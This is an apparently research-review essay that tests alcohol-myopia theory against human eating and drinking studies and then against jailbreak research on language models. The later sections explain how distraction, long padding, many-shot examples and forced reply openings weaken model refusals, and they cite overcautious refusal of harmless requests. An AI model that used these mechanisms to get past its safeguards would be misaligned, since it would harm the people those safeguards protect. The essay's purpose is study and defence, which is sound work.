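They did test something closer to the conflict prediction. If distraction works by hiding a dieter's reasons for restraint, it should have more effect on people who are trying to limit what they eat. Overall, the effect of distraction did not depend reliably on dietary restraint, but the pattern differed with the questionnaire used to measure restraint. On the Restraint Scale, which tends to pick out dieters who often lapse, the estimated increase in intake was 0.419 standard deviations among people with high scores and 0.027 among people with low scores. On another questionnaire, which may better capture successful restraint, the estimate for high scorers was −0.232. Both estimates for high scorers have intervals that include zero and rest on few studies. It remains possible that distraction mainly affects dieters who already struggle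 to limit what they eat.

Gough and colleagues found that distraction had a stronger effect on later eating. People who had eaten a fixed meal while distracted ate 0.419 standard deviations more at the next opportunity, and the effect remained significant after correction for publication bias. The usual explanation is that distraction weakens people's memory of the meal, so the finding is little evidence about restraint.

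### One adjustable task, conflicting results

Part of the disagreement could come from comparing distractors, such as watching television and remembering digits, that differ in much more than how much attention they take. To avoid this problem, Volz, Ward and Mann (2021), in *Eating Up Cognitive Resources*, used a single task with adjustable difficulty, the *n*-back. Participants followed a sequence of letters and decided whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places before it. In at least some of the experiments, they answered with a foot pedal, which left their hands free for eating.

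The results still conflicted. In three experiments, each participant ate under more than one level of load, and people ate less under the higher load. In three others, each participant ate under only one level. Those results were less consistent, but when the researchers combined them, people under higher load generally ate more. Volz and colleagues ran two more experiments to explain the conflict. Neither gave a clear answer, though people ate less under the higher load in both.

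The pattern was unstable across these experiments, and *Eating while distracted* lists the amounts of food eaten in some of them. In one experiment, with 114 students each tested at a single level of load, intake rose steadily with load. The control group, which held one digit in memory, ate 22.7 grams on average, and the groups that did the one-, two- and three-back tasks ate 36.4, 40.4 and 46.1 grams. In another experiment with the same tasks, the corresponding amounts were 37.0, 60.0, 37.1 and 50.9 grams.

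Volz and colleagues considered that load might stop people from thinking about their goal of eating less, or from noticing how tempting the food is. Attentional myopia allows for both, and which one happens should depend on whether the food or the goal is more salient. Making a task harder doesn't determine which is more salient, so these experiments don't refute the reversal prediction. They do show that even researchers who developed the theory cannot predict the effect of a load from its difficulty alone.

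A harder task can also affect behavior for reasons unrelated to attention. In an earlier *n*-back study, Mann, Moskovich and colleagues (2008, *Attention And The Self-Control Of Eating*) found that participants ate most when they did a three-back task so hard that they failed at it. The researchers linked this to earlier findings that dieters overeat after a failure. If that explanation is right, the hardest task increased eating because it discouraged participants.

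### Whether alcohol narrows attention

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred narrowed attention from behaviour. Other experiments have tested for it directly, often by measuring what drunk people notice or remember.

In a well-known test, people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks across the court. Many viewers don't notice, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed* (Harvey, Bayless and Hyams, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Clifasefi and colleagues in which 46 percent of sober participants noticed the gorilla but only 18 percent of drunk participants did. This result is consistent with the idea that alcohol narrows attention to the counting task.

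Harvey and colleagues tested drinkers in a student bar, using a version of the video with three unexpected events. They analysed results from 98 people, half of whom counted all the passes while the other half kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. On the easier task, people with more alcohol in their blood missed more of the unexpected events, and differences in blood alcohol accounted for 13 percent of the variation in the number missed. On the harder task, alcohol had no significant effect. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the harder task left no spare attention for alcohol to take away. But the difference between the two groups was itself not significant (P = 0.40), so the data do not establish that task difficulty matters. The participants also chose how much to drink, and heavier drinkers may differ from lighter ones in other ways.

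On the easier task in this study, people who had drunk more also counted less accurately, which complicates the case for the theory. If alcohol only narrowed attention to the most important thing, it should have had little effect on counting and mainly made people less likely to notice the gorilla. The fall in both counting accuracy and gorilla detection suggests that drinkers had less attention overall. The theory allows for this, but having less attention overall doesn't by itself show that people gave a larger share of it to the main task.

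The gorilla is also a problem for the idea of salience, because it is the most conspicuous thing in the video, yet drunk people miss it more often than sober people do. The theory can explain this if the task determines which cue is salient. But Harvey and colleagues note that the theory doesn't predict where drinkers will look when two salient things compete, such as an attacker's face and the gun the attacker has just drawn.

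Studies of witnesses give a more direct test of narrowing. If alcohol narrows attention, it should impair memory for the minor details of a scene more than for the central ones. Crossland and colleagues tested this in *Intoxicated witnesses* (2016). In the laboratory, participants watched a video of a staged theft while sober or at average blood alcohol levels of 0.06 or 0.09 percent, and tried to recall it a week later. Alcohol did not reduce their accuracy. In a second study, people on a night out watched the video at average levels of 0.05 or 0.14 percent. The drunker group recalled less in their own words but did no worse on a recognition test. Neither study found the predicted narrowing, but all the groups remembered the minor details poorly, which left little room for alcohol to impair that memory further.

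*A meta-analysis of the effects of acute alcohol intoxication on witness recall* (Jores, Colloff and colleagues, 2019) found that alcohol reduced the number of correct details witnesses recalled by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not significantly change the number of incorrect details. Drunk witnesses therefore seem to take in or retain less of a scene. Narrowed attention could cause this, but so could a general weakening of memory.

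### A preference for what came last

Alcohol may narrow attention in time more than in space. In *Effects of Alcohol on Sequential Information Processing* (2013), Fleming, Bartholow and colleagues argue that many tests seeming to support narrowing require people to divide attention between places or tasks, so alcohol could impair performance by making it harder to switch. Experiments designed to isolate spatial attention have often failed to support the theory. In one, by Saults and colleagues (2007), alcohol impaired people's memory for sequences but did not reduce the number of items they could hold in mind from a display.

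Fleming and colleagues gave 71 people a placebo or one of two doses of alcohol and had them press a button to classify each tone in a random series of high and low tones, played one every 1.6 seconds. People usually respond differently when a tone breaks the recent pattern, so the size of that difference indicates how much weight they give to earlier tones. The placebo group took 21.5 milliseconds longer when a tone differed from the one two places back than when it matched, but a change from the immediately preceding tone made no reliable difference. In the alcohol groups, a change from the preceding tone slowed responses by 16.4 milliseconds at the low dose and 5.3 at the high dose.

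Recordings of brain activity partly supported this result. In the placebo group, the brain response to a change from the tone two places back was larger than the response to a change from the preceding tone. In the alcohol groups, the two responses did not differ significantly. Alcohol thus seems to shift some weight towards the most recent information. The shift in response times, relative to the placebo group, was only one or two hundredths of a second. The larger dose did not produce a larger shift, although it should have if more alcohol means more narrowing. The tones also gave participants no reason to act or hold back. If the effect carries over to real decisions, a drinker who receives both an insult and a warning should respond more to whichever came last.

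### Stopping on a signal and stopping unprompted

A rival to the attentional narrowing explanation is that alcohol weakens the ability to stop. Liu, Grasman and colleagues (2020), in *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition*, tested two kinds of stopping in 106 young adults who drank alcohol, a placebo or water. In one task, participants sorted words from non-words but had to withhold their answer if the letters turned red. In the other, they followed a moving bottle with the mouse and could stop whenever they felt the urge. Following it to the end always earned more immediate points, while stopping earned fewer points and a lottery ticket. Alcohol impaired stopping in the second task but not in the first.

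That is a problem for the simplest version of the weak-brakes account, in which alcohol should impair stopping whether or not a signal prompts it. It fits alcohol myopia rather well, because the red letters were a salient inhibiting cue, whereas nothing on the screen in the bottle task signaled when to stop. But the tasks also differed in their rewards, so alcohol may have made the immediate points more attractive. Liu and colleagues also note that earlier studies often found that moderate to high doses slowed stopping on a signal.

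### Where the theory is strong and where it is weak

The best-supported part of the theory is that alcohol's effect depends on the cues in the situation. The studies of drink-driving and unprotected sex both show this, and blanket disinhibition can't explain it. For distraction, the experiments with dieters and smokers suggest the same, but they come mostly from one group of researchers.

The reversal prediction, the theory's most distinctive success, has held in the few tests that deliberately varied the cues. The many studies of distracted eating do not contradict it, because most of them leave open which cue was more salient. However, some of the positive tests were small, and the main result for alcohol concerns intentions rather than behavior. It is reasonable to treat the reversal as probably real, but not to rely on estimates of its size.

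The claim that distraction generally loosens restraint has much weaker support. The average effect on eating is small and may be zero, harder tasks do not reliably have a larger effect, and a moderate load can calm drunk people down. Support for the conflict prediction is mixed. The evidence that alcohol narrows attention is also mixed, since drinkers miss unexpected events but do not clearly lose minor details while retaining central ones. The finding that drinkers give extra weight to recent information is promising, but so far it rests on small effects in a simple task.

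## What the theory would mean inside a transformer, and the rival explanations

Before researchers can test the attentional theory on a language model, they have to decide what would count as a cue, as salience and as a shortage of attention. Cues are fairly easy to translate, but attentional capacity is much harder. Long prompts also affect attention weights in a way that differs from narrowing.

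### The theory's terms, applied to a model

| Human theory | Counterpart in a model | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Instigating cue | Text that makes compliance more likely, such as the request itself or an order to complete every task | Rise in compliance when they add the text |
| Inhibiting cue | Text that makes refusal more likely, such as words that reveal harm or a safety rule in the system prompt | Fall in compliance when they add the text |
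| Salience | How strongly a stretch of text draws attention, apart from its length | Its score advantage over other text |
| Capacity | How much text or how many tasks the model can handle before it loses track of the relevant parts | Accuracy on harmless tasks under the same load |
| Inhibition conflict | A harmful request that the model understands and could answer | Refusal normally, but a full answer once they remove the refusal direction |

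Training a model to be helpful and harmless rewards it both for answering requests and for declining harmful ones, so a harmful request creates something like inhibition conflict, while a harmless one does not. If the conflict prediction holds for models, distraction should greatly increase compliance with harmful requests and barely change how often the model answers harmless ones.

As in the human experiments, researchers need to set salience themselves instead of inferring it from behaviour. For example, they could repeat or move a safety rule and confirm that this changes the attention scores before they look at refusals.

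Capacity has no obvious counterpart in a transformer, since each attention head's weights always sum to one and are never used up. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, proposes two sources of load: irrelevant text, and interference left over from an earlier task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 85 percent accurate on multi-step questions without irrelevant text, and less accurate with it. Two smaller models scored zero with or without added load, so their results can't be used to test capacity. Adapala also measures the load from irrelevant text by the share of attention weight that text receives. By that definition, a fall in the request's share of attention is the load itself, so it can't also be evidence of the load's effects. Accuracy on harmless tasks is a better measure because it doesn't depend on assumptions about attention heads.

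### How dilution works

Suppose an attention head gives every token of the surrounding text the same score, and every token of the request a score that is higher by *d*. After softmax, a request token gets eᵈ times the weight of any other token. If the request has *m* tokens and the rest of the prompt has *n*, the request's attention share is

*p* = *m*·eᵈ ÷ (*m*·eᵈ + *n*).

Adding text increases *n* and leaves everything else alone, so *p* falls even though the request stands out from its surroundings as much as before. This is dilution. To keep *p* constant, the head has to increase *d*. Rearranging the formula gives

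*d* = ln *n* − ln *m* + ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

so the score advantage must grow with the logarithm of *n*, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the surrounding text. The table applies both formulas to a request of 20 tokens.

| Other tokens | Attention share if *d* stays at 2 | *d* needed to keep the share at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 6.6 |

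According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for an attention head to put half its attention on one of *N* tokens, that token must score about ln *N* above the average of the others. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the gap is about 11.5.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was 5.7. A head with that gap could give a 20-token request among 100,000 other tokens at most about 6 percent of its attention, and only if every request token had the highest score and every other token the lowest. The widest gap was 14.8, and a head with that gap could give the same request more than 99 percent, so the limit affects typical heads far more than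 the most selective ones.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that dilution is unavoidable in a long enough text. If a head's scores stay within fixed bounds, as they do in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, each token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The proof doesn't establish that this happens at the lengths people use. Dilution is not inevitable at those lengths, because a head can learn a larger score advantage if training rewards it for finding one sentence in a long text. Safety training may offer little such reward if most of the harmful requests in it are short.

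Designers can also change the attention calculation. One method multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length, so relevant text gains a larger score advantage in longer contexts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. This keeps the relevant tokens' share of attention constant as the context grows, provided their scores are far enough above the rest.

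In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document in its prompt that answers a query, then measured dilution in it directly. As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the target document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only 36 percent, so content from the other documents largely replaced the target's.

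Dilution can't explain all of this. Twenty times as many documents should have cut the ratio of target to other material about 20-fold, but judging by the study's figures, it fell about 350-fold. The target probably also lost some of its score advantage, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that its scores fell. Scaling the scores with log *N* raised the target's share of attention in that layer tenfold, though only to 1.9 percent, and correct answers rose from 0.2 percent to roughly 17 percent.

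A model can keep its attention concentrated and still attend to the wrong text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. A standard model spread its attention more widely as texts got longer, and log scaling roughly halved that increase. Two other designs, which attend to only a fixed number of blocks of text, barely spread their attention any further. One still found a hidden fact in 99 percent of 512,000-token texts. The other found it in 25 percent of 32,000-token texts and in none of the 512,000-token texts, because it increasingly ranked the wrong blocks first. In the terms of the human theory, the second design had enough capacity, but the wrong things were salient.

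### Why dilution is not narrowing

In the earlier example of the dieter, narrowing meant raising each cue's salience to a power *k*. Inside an attention head, this corresponds to multiplying every score by *k* before softmax. Dilution leaves the existing scores unchanged and adds more tokens that compete for attention.

To compare the two, suppose a prompt contains a 20-token request with a score advantage of 2, a 20-token competing task with an advantage of 3, and 1,000 tokens of other text. The table shows how a head would divide its attention.

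| | Request | Competing task | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 9.5% | 25.9% | 64.5% |
| Dilution (100,000 tokens of other text) | 0.15% | 0.40% | 99.5% |
| Narrowing (*k* = 3) | 4.7% | 94.7% | 0.6% |

Narrowing reduces attention to the request only because something else is more salient. Without the competing task, narrowing would raise the request's share of attention from 13 to 89 percent. Dilution reduces attention to both the request and the task, and the task still gets 2.7 times as much as the request.

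In the human theory, a person acts on the balance between cues to act and cues to hold back. Dilution that weakens both in the same proportion doesn't change that balance. It could still cause compliance if the model complies by default and refuses only when the refusal signal is strong enough. Zhao and colleagues propose roughly this under the name "refusal dilution", in which harmless reasoning pushes the refusal signal below a threshold. This is plausible, but the human theory has no such threshold.

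A long prompt does not have to dilute attention. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that if designers multiply attention scores by a factor that grows too fast with prompt length, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the weight. Correcting too strongly for dilution would therefore narrow attention instead, and a request buried in the prompt would get either most of the attention or almost none.

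Hu and colleagues found in *Attention Slipping* that some jailbreaks also reduce attention to the request without making the prompt longer. Dilution cannot explain this, so the added text must have become more salient relative to the request. That is closer to how a demanding second task is supposed to affect a dieter.

### The same words carry both cues

The man in the bar can attend to an insult and forget about arrest because the two are separate. In a harmful request, the same words usually specify what to produce and show that the model should refuse, so a model that stopped attending to them should be unable to answer. Hu and colleagues similarly argue, about a defence that sharpens attention, that a model concentrating on the text around a request may miss the request and fail to give a relevant answer.

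Models under distraction seem to read the harmful request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested prompts that mixed a harmful request with unrelated ones. GPT-4 complied with 44 percent of the 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 with 47 percent. Only 6 percent of GPT-4's replies and none of Claude's were off-topic or showed that the model had not understood. Both models also correctly answered a harmless control question under the same distraction, though this was a single easy question.

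Better evidence comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which measures the accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak makes it answer. Because the accuracy of harmful answers is hard to score, the researchers made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers. Attacks that rewrote the question reduced the models' accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent. Long prompts full of examples lowered accuracy only slightly, so they can weaken refusal while leaving the model's understanding of the question almost intact.

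In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lost under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to cause larger losses, even among the nine that used no cipher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that complex jailbreaks compete with reasoning for the same capacity, which would resemble cognitive load, but they didn't test this. The small loss in the strongest model makes it unlikely that jailbreaks generally work by hiding the request from the model.

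The best reply is that refusing and answering may depend on different attention heads. One head might detect signs of harm in the request while another extracts its content. If the first kind gave the request a smaller score advantage, a long prompt would affect it much more. For a 20-token request among 10,000 other tokens, the dilution formula implies that a head with an advantage of 2 gives the request 1.5 percent of its attention, while a head with an advantage of 6 gives it 45 percent. A model with both kinds of head could fail to detect the harm and still be able to answer the request.

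Some evidence suggests that such a division exists. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They copied the activations of single attention heads from a jailbroken run into an ordinary one to find which heads mattered, then switched those heads off. The jailbreak succeeded more often without some of them, which they called safety heads, and less often without others, which they called continuation heads.

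They also multiplied the output of selected heads by five in Llama 2 7B Chat. On one set of requests, the attack success rate was 16 percent without intervention, 4.4 percent with three safety heads amplified and 64.2 percent with three continuation heads amplified. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, so these figures mostly reflect how replies began. The experiment shows that some heads can push the model towards refusal and others towards compliance, but it does not show that distraction weakens the safety heads more than the others.

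Refusing and answering may also depend on attention to the request at different moments. The model computes new queries for each token of its reply, so it might give the request little attention at the point where it would normally refuse, start to answer, and then attend to the details as it writes. That would fit the separate signals for harmfulness and refusal that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found at different tokens. To test this, researchers would need to measure attention to the request throughout the reply, as well as at the end of the prompt.

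Under either version of the reply, the theory could no longer explain a jailbreak by a general shortage of attention alone. The shortage would have to affect refusal more than understanding.

### Rival explanations

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations of jailbreaks that don't depend on a shortage of attention. The first, competing objectives, is that models learn to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. When a prompt forbade the usual ways of refusing, GPT-4 complied with 25 percent of the harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions but kept their format, it complied with none. Both prompts made similar demands on attention, so the content of the instructions must explain the difference.

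Competing objectives resemble inhibition conflict in that both involve opposing pressures, but in the dieter example distraction changes only how much weight each cue gets, not how strong the cue is. An instruction that penalizes refusal is more like a host who insists that the dieter take the milkshake, which adds a new reason to drink it.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand an unusual prompt without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues put distracting instructions in this category. On this view, such prompts work because they are unfamiliar, even if they are easy to process. This explanation is a serious rival because long prompts and prompts with many tasks are probably also rare in safety training. Both accounts could be right if the attention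 heads that contribute to refusal never learned to pick out a harmful request in a long text.

When a long prompt consists of examples, learning from those examples is another possible explanation. A model can learn a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, so it may learn to comply from a long series of harmful questions with compliant answers. However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless examples and meaningless filler could weaken refusal about as much as harmful examples did in some open models. A model might still learn from harmless examples to answer whatever comes next, but it is harder to see what it could learn from meaningless text.

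A prompt can also conceal a request, so that the model works out what to produce without recognising it as harmful. This could matter for nested tasks, where the larger task may also obscure what the request is for. Disguise alone seems fairly weak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), encoding tricks produced unsafe responses 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.7 percent for role-play and templates. The benchmark can't show why encoding did worse, because models may have failed to decode the request, or the automated judge may have failed to understand the reply.

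Another possibility is that refusal depends too heavily on the first few words of the reply. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety training mostly affected the reply's opening tokens and had less effect later on. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that forcing a reply to begin with words of agreement raised compliance by an average of 44 percentage points in two open models. They removed the effect by training the models to respond as they would have without the forced opening. Distraction may likewise work by changing how the reply starts, since a model that does several tasks in order could begin with a harmless one and reach the harmful one after the point where it would normally refuse.

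According to the role-play explanation, these prompts succeed because they give the model a character or a fictional setting in which compliance seems appropriate. They can look like distraction because they are often long and elaborate.

### Observations that would separate them

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same jailbreak. Each nevertheless predicts something that a salience account does not.

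| Explanation | What compliance should depend on | Result that would favour it over salience |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Whether instructions make refusal costly | Neutral text of the same length and difficulty has little effect |
| Mismatched generalisation | How unlike safety training the prompt is | Safety training on similar prompts restores refusal without changing attention to the request |
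| Learning from examples | The number and content of the examples | Harmful examples work much better than filler of the same length |
| Concealment | Whether the model recognises the harm | The disguised request works just as well alone in a short prompt |
| Refusal in the first few tokens | How the reply begins | Refusal returns when the harmful task comes first in the reply, with the same tasks and text |
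| Role-play | The character or setting | A short role-play prompt works as well as a long one |

Gautam and colleagues found that role-play prompts drew attention away from the request to a similar extent whether the model complied or refused. A drop in attention during a successful jailbreak would therefore not be enough to support a salience account. Researchers would have to show that attention falls further when the model complies than when it refuses, or that restoring attention to the request brings refusal back.

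If distraction hides the inhibiting cue, the safety signal inside the model should weaken when a jailbreak succeeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that success correlated with changes in information's path through the model (r = 0.46) but not with suppression of safety features (r = −0.13). The reported significance levels imply only about 30 cases, too few to rule out a modest link. The attack also steered the model from one topic to another instead of overloading it.

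The reversal prediction offers the sharpest test of these explanations. Researchers could place a prominent safety reminder in the prompt and vary the load from a second task. The reminder alone might increase refusals under almost any of the explanations, but only the salience account predicts that it will work better under heavier load, as a diet reminder did for people who were holding nine digits in memory. Dilution predicts the opposite if the second task adds much text, because the reminder loses attention share along with everything else. The test would need requests that the model refuses only some of the time, since a model that already refuses everything cannot refuse more often.

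## Tests of refusal in long prompts and long conversations

A simple test of distraction is to add irrelevant text to a harmful request and see whether the model still refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. They also padded harmless tasks in the same way, which shows whether a model that has stopped refusing can still do the work.

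### Padding a harmful task

The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Its public test set has 44 different tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps. All the models could do these tasks without padding, so a failure was more likely to come from the padding than from the task.

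In the main tests, the padding was up to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles on subjects related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came before or after the task. An automated judge counted refusals, and a rubric was used to score how much of each task the model completed. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

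| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no longer tests |

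Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract reports that refusals fell to about 10 percent, while the body text reports that they halved, which would leave about 40 percent.

Grok refused less often with more padding but did no more harm, so its result does not look like disinhibition. Its refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens of padding, and its ability collapsed somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000. Its score on harmful tasks stayed close to the score without padding until that point, then collapsed too. With 200,000 tokens, Grok could not do even the harmless tasks.

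DeepSeek came closest to showing disinhibition. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly fewer of the harmful tasks and completed slightly more, but this change disappeared as the prompt approached the model's context limit.

### Why refusals moved in opposite directions

A salience account can in principle explain changes in refusal in both directions, because it also predicts reversals. But random tokens contain neither instigating nor inhibiting cues, and all the models read the same tasks. Explaining the results by salience therefore requires assuming that the signs of harm stood out more for GPT-4.1-nano and the instructions stood out more for Grok, and nobody measured either. Inferring salience from whether the models refused would be circular, like calling the food salient whenever the dieters ate.

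Long padding may simply have made each decision more erratic, which would move both models' refusal rates towards the middle. GPT-4.1-nano refused so rarely at first that its rate could hardly fall, while Grok's had much more room to fall than to rise. Whether erratic decisions are a sufficient explanation depends on which figure for Grok is right. If its refusals halved, both models ended up at around 40 percent, as expected if decisions became more erratic. If they fell to 10 percent, Grok went far past the middle, and this can't fully explain the change. GPT-5's rate did not drift at all, which counts against the explanation, though GPT-5 may just cope better with long prompts.

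GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals could be a reversal effect or a sign that the model broke down. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. The model's loss of ability on harmless tasks supports this suspicion. So does a further test with 800,000 tokens, in which the model refused less often than at 200,000 while its ability continued to decline.

The scores nevertheless suggest that the extra refusals were related to the harmfulness of the tasks. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score had halved on harmless tasks but fallen to about a third on harmful ones. If refusals were only a symptom of general breakdown, they should have been equally common on both, and both scores should have fallen by the same factor. The share of harmful tasks the model did not refuse fell from about 95 to 60 percent, a factor of 0.63. Multiplying this by the halving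 of ability gives 0.32, close to the observed third. This calculation is only suggestive, because the figures are rounded and the rubric gives partial credit when a model refuses midway.

The extra refusals may have causes other than a reversal effect, even if they were specific to harmful tasks. A model that has partly lost track of its instructions might decline anything that looks risky. The researchers also accessed the models through commercial providers, whose own safety filters may have caused some of the refusals. The evidence for a reversal would be stronger if a prominent warning had caused the increase, but the padding experiment did not include one.

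### Where the padding went and what it said

For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, padding after the task reduced performance on harmful tasks faster than padding before it. Dilution alone doesn't predict this, because its formula includes the number of competing tokens but not their position. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn in training to attend across such a large gap between an instruction and its execution. Drinkers also seem to give extra weight to what came last, but the effect in models may simply be due to the distance between the task and the response.

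The kind of padding also affected how much of the harmful tasks GPT-4.1-nano completed. It completed the least when the padding described other tasks, and progressively more with random tokens, related articles and fiction. Only the descriptions of other tasks resemble a competing demand on attention, so the ranking fits the idea that such demands are the most distracting. However, disinhibition would have led the model to do more of what it should have refused, and it did less. Some of the tasks described in the padding were also harmful, which alone could have prompted refusals.

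A small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work, and this share grew with longer padding, especially in Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts make models worse at detecting harm early. The agent's own recent steps may then put evidence of the task's nature at the end of the context, where the model can more easily notice it. If so, a test that records only the final outcome would miss a temporary loss of restraint.

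Long contexts do not necessarily weaken refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model with additional safety training. Both refused every explicit harmful request in a long context, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. This suggests that the difficulty lay more in recognising harm than in the amount of text. However, the two versions also refused 41.2 and 36.4 percent of harmless test requests, compared with 1.6 percent for the original model, so some of their reliability came from overcaution.

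### What many examples teach

Many-shot jailbreaking is the best-known jailbreak that uses a long prompt. It puts many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the harmful request itself. Anil and colleagues described it in 2024 and found that its strength follows a power law. Ackerman and Panickssery replicated this finding in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

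The law concerns how unlikely the model finds a particular harmful reply. Researchers measure this as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply, averaged over its tokens. A lower value means that the reply is more likely. With *n* examples, the value is roughly

negative log probability = *C* × *n*^(−α),

where *C* is the value with one example and α sets how fast it falls. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the value by the same factor. To take invented numbers, if *C* is 2 and α is 0.2, each doubling multiplies it by 0.87. One example gives a value of 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent for each token of the harmful reply. With 256 examples, the value is 0.66 and the probability is 52 percent.

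A plot of the logarithm of this value against the logarithm of *n* is a straight line with slope −α. Defences can raise the line or flatten it. If a defence only raises the line, an attacker needs more examples, but the attack should still succeed with a long enough context. If the line is flat, adding examples does not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the line without changing its slope, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that their training flattened the slope substantially. They trained the model on about 4,000 prompts, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by proper refusals. With the largest number of examples that fit, two automated judges rated 21 to 46 percent of the original model's replies to harmful questions as inappropriate, depending on the judge and the set of questions. After training, they rated 1 to 4 percent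 as inappropriate. The trained model was no worse at learning harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The experiment covered one small model and at most 48 examples, so the slope might still steepen with hundreds.

The success of this training fits mismatched generalisation, which attributes jailbreaks to gaps in safety training. It doesn't rule out a salience account, since attention heads may have learned from the training to pick out the final request. Ackerman and Panickssery did not measure attention to that request.

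Their results with insults show that many-shot jailbreaking is a poor test of distraction. The examples in the prompt showed an assistant insulting the user. The original model insulted the user or otherwise replied inappropriately 2 percent of the time with no examples, 42 percent with four and 96 or 97 percent with 48. The model was copying a pattern, since four short exchanges add too little length for dilution or a shortage of capacity to plausibly explain the rise from 2 to 42 percent.

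The other result comes from a defence that removes the special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to use substitutes. On the three sets of harmful questions, this reduced the original model's inappropriate replies to 1 percent or less with the maximum number of examples, although the prompts still contained long series of harmful exchanges. The effect therefore depends on whether the model treats the examples as a conversation to continue. Ackerman and Panickssery caution that their small model may have failed to interpret the substitute markers, so larger models might benefit less from this defence.

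Harmful examples both lengthen the prompt and teach the model to comply, so either effect could cause a drop in refusals. Neutral filler is the better test of distraction because it lengthens the prompt without demonstrating compliance.

### Length against content

Kim and colleagues varied the length of prompts, up to 128,000 tokens, separately from the number of examples in them. They used densities equivalent to 128, 512 or 2,048 examples in the longest prompt. The jailbreak success rate followed prompt length more closely than the number of examples. If models were only learning from the examples, having sixteen times as many at the same length should have made a marked difference.

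The subject of the harmful examples also made little difference, and ordinary prose with no questions or answers could weaken refusal too. Before its instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as if it was learning from the examples: harmful ones raised the success rate and harmless ones did little. After instruction training, harmful examples worked less well but harmless ones worked better. The training had apparently suppressed the copying of harmful patterns and left, or created, some other weakness in long prompts.

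This is the best behavioural evidence that long neutral text can loosen restraint, but in the main experiments every prompt also carried an instruction that encouraged harmful answers. That instruction was the same at every length, so it can't by itself explain the changes with length. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly refused until the prompt approached its maximum length. Length therefore seems to have weakened refusal mainly when something else was already pushing the model to comply.

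This resembles the human theory's conflict prediction but supports it only weakly, since almost any account predicts that a model under pressure will comply more easily. The padding experiment may have found no general fall in refusals partly because it had no hostile instruction.

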